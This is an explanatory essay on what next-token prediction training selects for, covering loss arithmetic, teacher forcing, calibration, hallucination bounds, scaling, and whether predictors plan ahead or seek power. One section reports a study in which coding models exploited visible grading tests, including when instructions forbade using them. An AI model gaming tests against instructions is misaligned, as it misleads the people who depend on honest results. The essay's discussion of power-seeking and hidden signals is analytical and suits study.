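# What next-token prediction training selects for: accuracy, foresight, goals and power-seeking

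## What happens when a model is trained to predict the next token?

Next-token prediction is the task on which developers first train large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as GPT, Claude and Llama. The developer gathers a large body of text, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the network so that, at each point in the text, the network gives more probability to whatever actually came next. Most of a model's ability with grammar, arithmetic, history or human motives originates in this training. Some people conclude that a predictor is passive and has no stake in the world its text describes. Others conclude that any system trained hard enough towards a target will come to seek resources and influence, since those help with almost any target. Which view is closer to the truth depends on details of the training process that both sides tend to overlook.

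### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts: a word or part of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, tens of thousands of them or more. When the model receives some text, what comes out is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which their model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". (A real model would keep a little probability back for every other token too.)

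Grading such an output takes no human judgement, because the text already contains the actual next token. The standard grade, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, which give a loss in nats, the loss is −log 0.44, or 0.82, if the next word is "all", and −log 0.08, or 2.53, if it is "that". The loss would be zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

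Averaging this cost over a stretch of T tokens gives the prediction loss, which textbooks also call cross-entropy:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, the sum runs over all T positions, and p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}) is the probability that the model gave to x_t after receiving the tokens before it. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22 nats, so the average, L, is 0.77 nats. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.1, the model's probability for the whole text, and −log 0.1 divided by three is also 0.77. Lowering the loss on a text is therefore the same as raising the probability of the whole text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this the fundamental training objective of modern language models. The formula has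 no term for whether the text is true, whether a reader finds it useful, or what happens after someone reads it.

### One update, worked by hand

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have billions of them and some have around a trillion. Each weight has a slope: how fast the loss would rise or fall if that one weight grew slightly. The full list of slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its slope:

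new weights = old weights − α × gradient

The learning rate, α, sets the size of the step. The program then repeats the process with another batch of text.

Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens and the text "The children fed the", which continues with "geese". The model gives 0.5 to "ducks", 0.3 to "geese" and 0.2 to "swans", so the loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20 nats. The probabilities come from three raw scores that the network computes. A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total: p_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k). Substituting this into the loss gives log Σ exp(s_k) − s_geese. The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its chapter *Softmax Regression*, carries out the differentiation, and the result is short. The slope for each score is the probability the model gave to that token, minus 1 if the token is the one in the text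 and minus 0 if it is not. With a learning rate of 0.1, and treating the scores as if the program could move them directly, one update looks like this:

| Token | Probability before | In the text? | Slope | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ducks | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.479 |
| geese | 0.30 | 1 | −0.7 | +0.07 | 0.324 |
| swans | 0.20 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.197 |

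The score for "geese" rises, the other two fall, and the loss on this token drops from 1.20 to 1.13. The slopes sum to zero, and the score for "ducks" falls more than the score for "swans" because the model had given "ducks" more probability. The slope on the correct token's score gets closer to zero as that token's probability rises. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example where the correct answer already has a probability of 0.69, and the slope on its score is only −0.31.

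In a real network, the update changes the weights that produced the scores. Backpropagation calculates the slope for each weight, working backwards from the scores layer by layer. In the last layer, if a weight carries an internal signal of strength 2 into the score for "geese", its slope is −0.7 × 2 = −1.4, and the weight increases. If the signal was 0 on this text, the slope is 0 and the weight doesn't change. If the signal is active in passages about farms, it will raise the score for "geese" a little more in the next such passage. This is what people mean when they say that gradient descent strengthens whatever computation makes the predictions more accurate. Nobody has to know what the signal represents, and the weights carrying two equally strong signals into this score increase equally, whatever those signals do in other contexts.

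### Training on real text, generating from one's own

Suppose the full sentence is "The children fed the geese some bread." To predict "some", the model receives "The children fed the geese", even though it gave "ducks" a higher probability than "geese". This is teacher forcing, training in which the model always continues from the real earlier text and never from its own output. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, credit the method to Williams and Zipser (1989) and object that people often conflate it with how a model works in use. Under teacher forcing, the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens but doesn't choose one. The program compares those probabilities with the text, which then continues as written.

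To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again, so each token affects the ones after it. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* is likely to begin its answer with "Charles". With "Charles" now in its input, the model may well give "Darwin" the highest probability.

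A model can do well at the training task and still make mistakes when generating text. If it has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87 per cent. Critics of language models have relied heavily on this calculation. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that it shows how a model can fail to carry out a plan during generation, but leaves open whether the model learned to predict real text almost perfectly. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) adds that a model trained only on real text may behave inconsistently when it is given its own tokens, particularly ones it did not see in training. Models that reason in writing face another mismatch between training and use. Their users care about the final answer, as *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) points out, whereas teacher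 forcing grades each intermediate token against a real one.

Teacher forcing doesn't directly correct these errors, because the loss never measures what would follow from the model's own output. Under teacher forcing, the model also can't influence what it has to predict next, because its outputs never enter the text.

### The base model and what comes after it

A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may answer it, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

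Predicting the next token can require considerable ability. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give two examples in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic. Continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires some method of multiplying. Continuing a story about a man whose former colleague asks him for a recommendation for a job he secretly wants requires some representation of his motives. They add that a base model can serve as a crude assistant with no change to its weights. Askell and colleagues (2021) did this by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, which made another helpful reply the likely continuation.

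Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In instruction tuning, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, developers continue training the model to predict tokens, but on instructions paired with appropriate responses that somebody selected. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of outputs that earned it a high score. The result is a system that answers as a particular character. Marks and colleagues call this character "the Assistant" and distinguish it from the network that predicts its words. The distinction is useful because a statement about what "the model" wants could refer to either one. A claim that is true of a base model may also be false of the chatbot made from it.

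The boundary between next-token prediction and other kinds of training is not sharp. Li and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to text that developers normally use for plain prediction. Their model reasons in writing, proposes the next sentence, and receives 1 point if a second model judges that the sentence matches the meaning of the real continuation, and 0 if not. The method raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 3 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. One could fairly describe this as training a model to predict text. But the model reads its own reasoning before it answers, and the training rewards reasoning that leads to a matching sentence. "Trained to predict text" is therefore not much use as a description unless we also know whether the model's own output became part of what it read before it was graded.

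### In what sense this is selection

Writers on AI often say that training "selects" for certain traits. Selection pressure here means the tendency of training to strengthen computations that lower the loss and weaken those that raise it. The term comes from biology, as do many arguments about AI.

The comparison between evolution and gradient descent holds up rather well mathematically. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a very simple form of artificial evolution. They took a single network and repeatedly added a small random change to every weight. They always kept changes that lowered the loss and sometimes kept changes that raised it, less often the larger the rise. They proved that, in the limit of very small mutations, the weights follow gradient descent plus random noise, and that the noise averages out over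 many runs. The result needs only one copy of the network, so the lack of a population in AI training is less of a difference than it looks. But the proof does not cover interacting populations or changing network designs, and real organisms compete, mate and split into species.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, casts the net wider. Frank, an evolutionary biologist, starts from the Price equation, an accounting identity for how the average value of a trait changes in a population, and derives one form for natural selection, gradient descent and many other methods:

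change = M f + b + ξ

The term f is the slope of performance with respect to each trait or weight, M rescales that slope, b covers momentum and similar biases, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, M is the pattern of variation in the population, so a trait that does not vary cannot respond to selection. In plain gradient descent, M is only a constant. Frank says the law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, which limits what we can infer from it, since two processes can share the form and produce very different results.

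Evolution and gradient descent differ first in how they find an improvement. Mutations are random, and in a space of a billion weights, typically only about one thirty-thousandth of a random step's length lies along the best direction. Backpropagation computes that direction directly. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman likes the analogy with evolution but calls backpropagation a vastly more efficient way to calculate the same update.

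Natural selection and gradient descent also differ in capacity. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, note that the instructions for building a human had to fit into roughly 750 megabytes of DNA, whereas gradient descent adjusts every one of billions or trillions of weights on every batch. They think this matters for character because, with so few genes available, making people who really were friendly was a simple way of making people who looked friendly. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so it relies less on that shortcut. The point about capacity is solid, but the account of friendship is a guess about human prehistory, and they concede that evolutionary biologists have no complete theory of how such traits arose.

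Evolution and training also differ in what they produce. The forum essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution produced genomes, from which brains grow and then learn, while a training run produces the network itself. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that animals perform billions of steps of learning in a lifetime, all of which is lost when they die, whereas a trained network keeps its weights from one update to the next. Evolution's failure to give humans an abstract wish to spread their genes is therefore weak evidence about what training can or cannot put into a network. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* still grants the modest version of the argument, that a process can select for one thing and produce a creature with different goals.

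Selective breeding is closer to training than natural selection is in one respect, because people set the test. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and in what surroundings, and developers decide which text the model trains on. Li and colleagues, for instance, removed near-duplicates from their web text, masked personal information, and filtered what was left with fixed rules and then with another model's judgement of quality. Nobody chose the test that wild organisms face, and it shifts as rivals and parasites evolve in response, while a fixed collection of text does not react to the model. But a breeder has to wait for a promising puppy to turn up by chance, whereas in training the arithmetic of the update determines which computations grow. A breeder also judges the whole dog and will not breed from one that performs well at shows but bites at home, whereas prediction training includes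 no such inspection of the model.

### Three questions to keep apart

Many of these arguments fail because they confuse what training optimises with what would help achieve it, or with what the trained system pursues. These three can differ widely, as they do in human reproduction. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, and a man today could leave a great many by donating to as many sperm banks as possible. Hardly any man does this, because people pursue food, company, sex, status and children they can raise, and few care how many copies of their genes they pass on.

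The developer's code determines what a language model's training optimises. In plain next-token prediction, this is L, computed on text the developer chose. What would help lower L also depends on the wider world. More computing power would be useful to a system that wanted low loss, and so would control over what people write, since it could make their writing easier to predict. These things are instrumental, meaning that they are useful as means to something else. But training does not reinforce a strategy merely because it would lower the loss if the model tried it. Gradient descent responds only to what the network computed on the training text and how the loss on that text would change if its weights changed slightly.

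Finding out what a trained model pursues, if anything, requires evidence from the finished network. As a reader commented on *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a low loss does not show how the network achieves it, so the loss alone doesn't tell us much about how the network will behave outside training.

A model might seek power or have no aims at all, but the training objective alone doesn't establish either. Power would help with prediction, but training doesn't necessarily turn a useful means into a learned aim. Nor does a loss that rewards only accuracy show that the trained network has no aims. Even the people who build present-day assistants are unsure what is true of them. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has some agency of its own and plays the Assistant for its own reasons, or works more like a simulation engine in which the Assistant is one of the characters.

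## Which behaviours lower the prediction loss?

In a large body of text, the same words often have different continuations, so the loss depends on how a model divides its probability among them. Suppose that a certain opening continues with "yes" 70 per cent of the time and with "no" 30 per cent of the time. A model that reports exactly those probabilities pays, on average,

0.7 × (−log 0.7) + 0.3 × (−log 0.3) = 0.611 nats

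A model that answers 90/10 has an average loss of 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.765 nats. Its loss is about 0.25 nats lower than the first model's when "yes" comes up and about 1.10 nats higher when "no" does, and "no" comes up often enough to make its average loss higher. Even a model that answers 50/50 does better, at 0.693 nats. A test that scored only the top guess would give 70/30 and 90/10 the same mark.

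### Entropy and divergence

The example is one case of a general identity. Let p(x) be the share of cases in which token x follows a given opening, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the continuation is. It does not depend on q, so no change to the model can lower it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the text's distribution and the model's. In the example, the entropy is 0.611 nats and the divergence of the 90/10 model is 0.154 nats.

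The divergence is never negative. For any positive number z, log z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over p shows that minus the divergence is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only if q(x) equals p(x) for every token. The expected loss is therefore lowest exactly when the model assigns each token its true probability given everything before it.

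"True" here refers to the source of the text, which is larger than any one collection of documents, and not to the world the text describes. An opening of several hundred tokens usually occurs only once, so a model has to estimate the probabilities of what follows from other passages that resemble it. If training repeats a small collection many times, the model can instead lower its training loss by memorising it.

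### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. Prediction training pushes a model towards the same property. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model that is 70 per cent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 per cent of them. Lowering its confidence to 60 per cent would reduce its loss, by about 0.02 nats per question if each question had two possible answers. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Applying this result to real models requires the mild assumption that training finds such easy improvements.

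Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider all outputs to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and scale those probabilities by a common factor. The slope of the loss with respect to that factor is equal in size to the gap between how often the model produces such outputs and how often they occur in the text. Unless the gap is zero, gradient descent can still lower the loss by rescaling these probabilities.

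Results from Nakkiran and colleagues fit the theory. They drew fifty answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 such evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Models were also poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned in writing before answering. This is consistent with the theory, because a model cannot adjust its confidence in an answer it has yet to work out.

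However, a model could pass Kalai and colleagues' calibration test without having learned anything, by giving every possible document the same probability. To lower the loss further, a model has to distinguish between contexts that are followed by different text.

### Who is writing, and what came before

Suppose half the documents in a collection are British and half American, and a model has to predict whether the next word is "colour" or "color". Without other evidence, its best prediction is 50 per cent for each, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats. If "centre" appeared two paragraphs earlier, a model that uses this evidence can give "colour" a probability of 99 per cent, which reduces the loss to 0.01 nats when "colour" appears. Inferring the writer's purpose can lower the loss in the same way. A paragraph praising a telephone is more likely to go on to mention its weak battery in a review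 than in an advertisement.

The best prediction is generally an average of what each kind of author would write next, weighted by how likely each kind is given the text so far. Training therefore favours any computation that infers the author's nationality, expertise, mood or intentions, so long as these affect the words. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained a small network on records of chess games without giving it the players' ratings. Mapping the network's internal states showed that they reflected which side was ahead and who was playing.

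Predicting the next word often depends on text further back than the last few words. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "She lost it and was completely out of", which continues with "her mind", while the version beginning with "He" continues with "his mind". Language models of the 1980s looked only at the previous two words, so they could not tell the two sentences apart and had to be wrong at least half the time on such pairs. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of several model families and found that copying from earlier text was the first skill to appear, because it is useful so often.

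Models can keep using clues in a prompt when users don't want them to. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave five models difficult programming tasks, sometimes with the tests that would grade the code. Without the tests, the models solved between 15.5 and 24.4 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt. With the full tests in view, they solved between 37.2 and 54.7 per cent, and this range includes runs in which the instructions forbade them to use the tests. Developers had already trained these models beyond next-token prediction, so the experiment can't show how much of the habit came from prediction training. But prediction training does favour using any clue that makes the next token less uncertain, even if the clue was included for another purpose.

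### Errors and falsehoods at their natural rate

Suppose the 70/30 opening introduces a popular myth, and 70 per cent of the documents repeat it. A model still gets the lowest loss by giving the myth a probability of 70 per cent. A model that gave the truth 90 per cent would have a higher loss, even if it had all the evidence it needed to recognise the myth as false. Earlier text changes the proportions, since an astronomy textbook and a chain email differ in how often they repeat myths, but the best prediction in each setting matches the rate there. The same applies to spelling mistakes, bad arithmetic and the next move of a power-hungry king in a novel.

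Kalai and colleagues call the copying of factual errors "garbage in, garbage out". Their main result is more surprising: a base model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. They begin by turning the model into a judge of whether a statement is valid. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a threshold probability, and its test consists half of valid statements from the text and half of random errors. They then prove that

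err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, err_iiv is the judge's error rate ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"), |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is the miscalibration described above. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, the judge can do little better than guess at random, so its error rate approaches one half and the bound on the model's error rate approaches 1.

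Birthdays are like this, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound, which holds with at least 99 per cent probability:

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 log N) / √N − δ

The singleton rate, sr, is the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. The term min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the correction terms lower this bound only to about 19 per cent. With a million examples they lower it by 12 points, so the bound is much weaker for small collections.

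Birthdays that appear only once in the training data matter, even though a model can memorise them, because the share of facts seen exactly once is a good estimate of how often the next question will concern a fact never seen. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. A base model has learned that a date comes next in an obituary, so when the name is new, it spreads its probability over the possible dates. Sampling from those probabilities will produce a precise and almost certainly false date.

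A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" whenever it had no answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that such a model is easy to build from a database of answers and a calculator. But it would predict obituaries poorly, because they rarely say "I don't know". The bound applies to calibrated models that generate text by sampling, and post-training can move a model away from it.

The mathematics also uses a shallow notion of truth. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in the earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia had left out.

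### Can prediction demand more ability than the authors had?

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that training a model to match human text, mistakes included, doesn't limit its abilities to the human level, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The writer chose the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy, but the model receives the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. If each prime has 300 digits, a model that can't factor the product has a loss of about 2.3 nats for each digit of the first prime, or 690 nats in all. Almost all of that loss is divergence, which a more capable model could avoid, because the product determines the primes and so leaves almost no entropy.

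Yudkowsky does not expect language models to factor such numbers, and his other examples are closer to ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, which the researchers may not have foreseen. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting a particular person's mistake requires knowing that person very well. Writers also spend hours revising passages that a model must predict with one pass through its layers per token.

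*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* claims that predicting text is a harder task than being a human, and calls this "naked mathematical truth". One reader called the comparison a type error. Human brains also predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would take unlimited ability too, so a fair comparison has to state how well each task must be done. Yudkowsky replied that he was answering the narrower argument that a system trained to imitate people cannot become more capable than they are. He is right to reject that argument, because the loss keeps falling as predictions improve, with no stopping point at human ability. Another reader objected that real networks, with limited size and data, may never come near perfect prediction. That is a fair point against treating the training incentive as a forecast of ability, and only experiments can settle how far a particular network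 gets.

Language models predict the next token of web text more accurately than human readers do. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token of web pages. They were right 29 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for GPT-3, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven participants who made more than 500 guesses each did no better than average. The gap was considerably smaller on tokens that were whole words, so part of it may reflect people's unfamiliarity with tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that models may win by storing more general knowledge, and could still be bad at planning. The participants were also reading other people's text, so they lacked the writer's knowledge of what was coming.

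Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested the example of the results section more directly in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took recent abstracts from a neuroscience journal and made a second version of each with a different but plausible finding. A model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, a measure that rises and falls with the average loss. Models picked the real result 81.4 per cent of the time, compared with 63.4 per cent for 171 neuroscientists. Base models did better than versions tuned for conversation. Models did much worse when given only the sentences containing the results, so they were drawing on the background and methods. Checks for memorisation found no sign of it. However, choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than predicting a finding without being shown any options.

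*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order also excelled at this test, so models that do well on it may not have processed the papers as a scientist would. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's further suggestion that a system that predicts human writing well may not think in a human way.

An ability that helps a model predict people does not always show in what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every author is equally likely to respond to every situation, the model with the lowest loss is the average of the authors' probabilities. If a program samples from these probabilities unchanged, the model cannot outperform the best author. But a program can also sample at a low temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Suppose a hundred players each find the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise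 make different mistakes. An accurate model gives the best move a probability of 40 per cent, and at a temperature near zero it plays that move every time.

Two of their chess networks behaved this way. One was trained only on players rated up to 1000 and the other on players rated up to 1300, and at low temperature both played at about 1500. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, apparently because its training games were less varied. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with invented facts. A model trained on a hundred simulated experts, each right about only 20 per cent of the facts, answered over 80 per cent correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

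Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model can surpass the people who wrote its training data. If experts write mostly about their own subjects, a model can learn law from lawyers and codes from cryptographers, and so cover more subjects than any one of them. A model may also combine a fact known only to one author with a fact known only to another. Both abilities come from the inferences about authors and subjects that prediction already favours, not from voting.

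### How strong is the selection?

A behaviour can lower the loss and still have almost no effect on training. The amount it takes off the average loss is the share of tokens on which it helps, multiplied by the average reduction on those tokens. A behaviour that reduces the loss by 2 nats on one token in a million lowers the average by 0.000002 nats per token. One that reduces it by only 0.01 nats, but on one token in ten, lowers the average by 0.001 nats per token, or 500 times as much. If the same change to the weights makes other predictions worse, the resulting increase in average loss has to be subtracted.

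In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills or facts, which they call quanta. They assume that each one lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, so its total effect depends only on its frequency. They also assume that frequencies follow a power law, with the k-th most common skill useful on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. After a model has learned the n most common skills, the remaining reducible loss is proportional to n^−α. They also suggest that the number of training steps needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p, where p is its frequency. On that assumption, a skill that helps on one token in a million takes a thousand times as long to learn as one that helps on one in a thousand. A small network may run out of capacity before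 it learns the rare skill.

A test of this idea trained networks on 500 artificial puzzles, each of which asked whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. The most common puzzle came up about 630 times as often as the hundredth most common. The networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped, but the average loss across all the puzzles fell smoothly. The flat stretches matter for any argument about what training selects for, because they show that a skill can lower the loss once complete but give gradient descent very little signal at the start.

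Michaud and colleagues measured losses on real language for the Pythia models, a family of different sizes trained on the same text. On some tokens the loss fell abruptly at one size, but on most it fell at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to the same prediction. The models predicted a great many tokens almost perfectly, and most of the average loss came from hard tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats each. Better predictions on the easy tokens would therefore lower the average loss very little, even though there are so many of them.

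Later work suggests that frequency is only part of the explanation. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. Its alternative, the "Domino" model, seems to agree better with published results but doesn't fully describe them either. Liu and colleagues found that different models learned their 91 tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. The order ran from copying to simple string operations, then logic and basic world knowledge, then multi-step arithmetic. Composite tasks mostly appeared after their component tasks. The order was consistent across models when a task counted as learned at a fixed accuracy, but not when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score.

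They did not measure how often each skill was useful, so their result doesn't contradict the frequency account. But one of the models was trained largely on code and another largely on ordinary prose, and the useful skills presumably differ in frequency between the two. Since the order held across both models, it probably depends partly on how difficult the skills are and on which skills build on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists frequency, domino effects and prerequisites as competing explanations. Multiplying how often a behaviour is useful by how much it lowers the loss each time is therefore a good measure of how much it lowers the loss overall, but a rougher guide to when, or whether, training will produce it.

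### Models the loss cannot tell apart

A behaviour that never appears on the training text cannot lower the loss on that text, whatever its effects elsewhere. For example, two models can assign the same probabilities as each other to every token in the training text, even if one adds numbers by a general rule and the other has stored the answer to every sum in the text. Their losses are then identical, although they may give different answers to a new sum. Which of the two models training finds depends on things other than the loss on that text.

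Models that differ only on very rare text are almost as hard to separate. If a model behaves strangely after a phrase that occurs once in a trillion tokens, and each occurrence adds 5 nats to its total loss, its average loss per token rises by five trillionths of a nat.

Even perfect prediction does not determine how a network works internally. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) note that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can predict every next token correctly without forming a compact summary of the situation the text describes. It doesn't need one because it can look back at any earlier token. They compare this with Ptolemy's Earth-centred model of the heavens, which predicted what observers on Earth would see but implied that the Moon was twice as close at some times as at others. Copernicus's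 simpler model also made predictions that held away from the Earth. To encourage a transformer to form a compact summary, Teoh and colleagues added a second term to the loss, which trains the network to predict its own next internal state.

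## Does a next-token predictor look ahead?

People often call language models myopic because the loss is computed one token at a time. The forum essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three meanings of the word. A model is cognitively myopic if it does not think about the future at all. It is prediction-myopic if training shapes what it computes at each token only to improve the next prediction. It is consequence-blind if its outputs do not depend on what they will cause.

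Someone guessing the moves of a recorded chess game, one at a time, shows that one of these properties can be present without the others. Thinking several moves ahead improves each guess, and a quiet stretch of the game is a good time to work out something that will help with later guesses. But no guess changes the game, which is already over. The essay argues that training on human text puts a language model in much the same position, and that this training is consequence-blind but does not make the model cognitively myopic or prediction-myopic.

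### Thinking ahead to predict the next token

Suppose a strong player gives up a queen to force checkmate three moves later. A model that only compares the pieces left on the board might give the sacrifice a probability of 1 per cent, for a loss of 4.6 nats. A model that works out the opponent's replies might give it 90 per cent, for a loss of 0.1 nats. This reduction is entirely in the loss on the next token, so training can favour looking ahead even if the loss on later tokens is ignored.

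Choosing between "a" and "an" is a smaller version of this problem. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model cannot reliably predict "an" without anticipating "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested this on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", the more common word, while the largest chose "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. The larger models had features (internal signals tied to a recognisable concept) for the word "accountant". Setting such features to zero made the models less likely to produce "an" where they had previously succeeded, and amplifying them made "an" much more likely where they had failed. Models below 14 billion parameters could do the arithmetic in a counting problem and still write "there are 1 dog", so being able to work out the coming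 number did not ensure that they chose a verb to match it.

### How a later loss reaches an earlier token

Whether a model is prediction-myopic depends on its architecture. A transformer runs the same stack of layers at every token, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called its hidden state. Attention lets a layer also use the hidden states of earlier tokens. It computes a weight for each earlier token and adds up signals from their states according to those weights. No token's hidden state depends on the tokens after it.

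During training, backpropagation follows the same connections in reverse. Take the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", which extends an example from the essay. At "Tower", the next token is almost certainly "is", and the tower's location does not help to predict it. Suppose that one weight, w, nonetheless multiplies an incoming signal of strength 2 to produce an internal note about Paris. Later, at "in", attention gives the state at "Tower" a weight of 0.5, so half the note's strength goes into the score for "Paris". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.3, the slope on that score is −0.7. Holding the attention weight fixed, the chain rule gives the slope for w:

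−0.7 × 0.5 × 2 = −0.7

Gradient descent therefore increases w, although the note had no effect on the prediction of "is". If the note interfered with that prediction and added 0.2 to the slope, the total would be −0.5 and w would still grow. Training can make the next prediction slightly worse when that improves a later one.

In general, let ℓ_j be the loss at position j, and let θ_i be the weights as the network uses them at position i. Every position shares the same weights, so the gradient adds up the effect of each use on each loss:

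∇L = (1/T) Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

The terms with j = i reward computation for improving the prediction at its own position, while those with j > i reward it for improving later predictions. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) identifies these "off-diagonal" terms as the training signal for pre-caching, which means computing something at one token that is useless there but helps to predict later tokens.

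None of these paths runs through the model's output. Under teacher forcing, the position after "Tower" receives the real "is" whatever the model predicts, so the gradient of every later loss with respect to the probabilities at "Tower" is zero.

A reader's comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reduces the argument to a model with three parts. The training data are triples (x, z1, z2), and the model works like this:

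y = f(x)

prediction of z1 = g1(y)

prediction of z2 = g2(y, z1)

The part called f turns x into an internal representation, y, which g1 and g2 both use. Training adjusts f and g1 to reduce the loss on z1, and f and g2 to reduce the loss on z2. As in teacher forcing, g2 receives the real z1, not g1's prediction of it.

Suppose that z2 is always 0 when z1 is 0, but hard to predict when z1 is 1. A system that could choose z1 to minimise loss would always choose 0. But g1 can't make z2 easier to predict by predicting 0 more often, because z2 is paired with the z1 in the data, whatever g1 predicts. Nor will g1 learn to hide information for g2 in its answer. In the commenter's example, z1 is the x-th Fibonacci number and z2 is the next one, so if x is 10, z1 is 55 and z2 is 89. If g2 were too small to compute 89 from scratch, g1 could help by answering 55.0000000000034, with the previous number,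 34, hidden in the decimals. Then g2 would only have to add 55 and 34. Training does not favour this, because g2 never receives g1's answer and the extra decimals raise the loss on z1.

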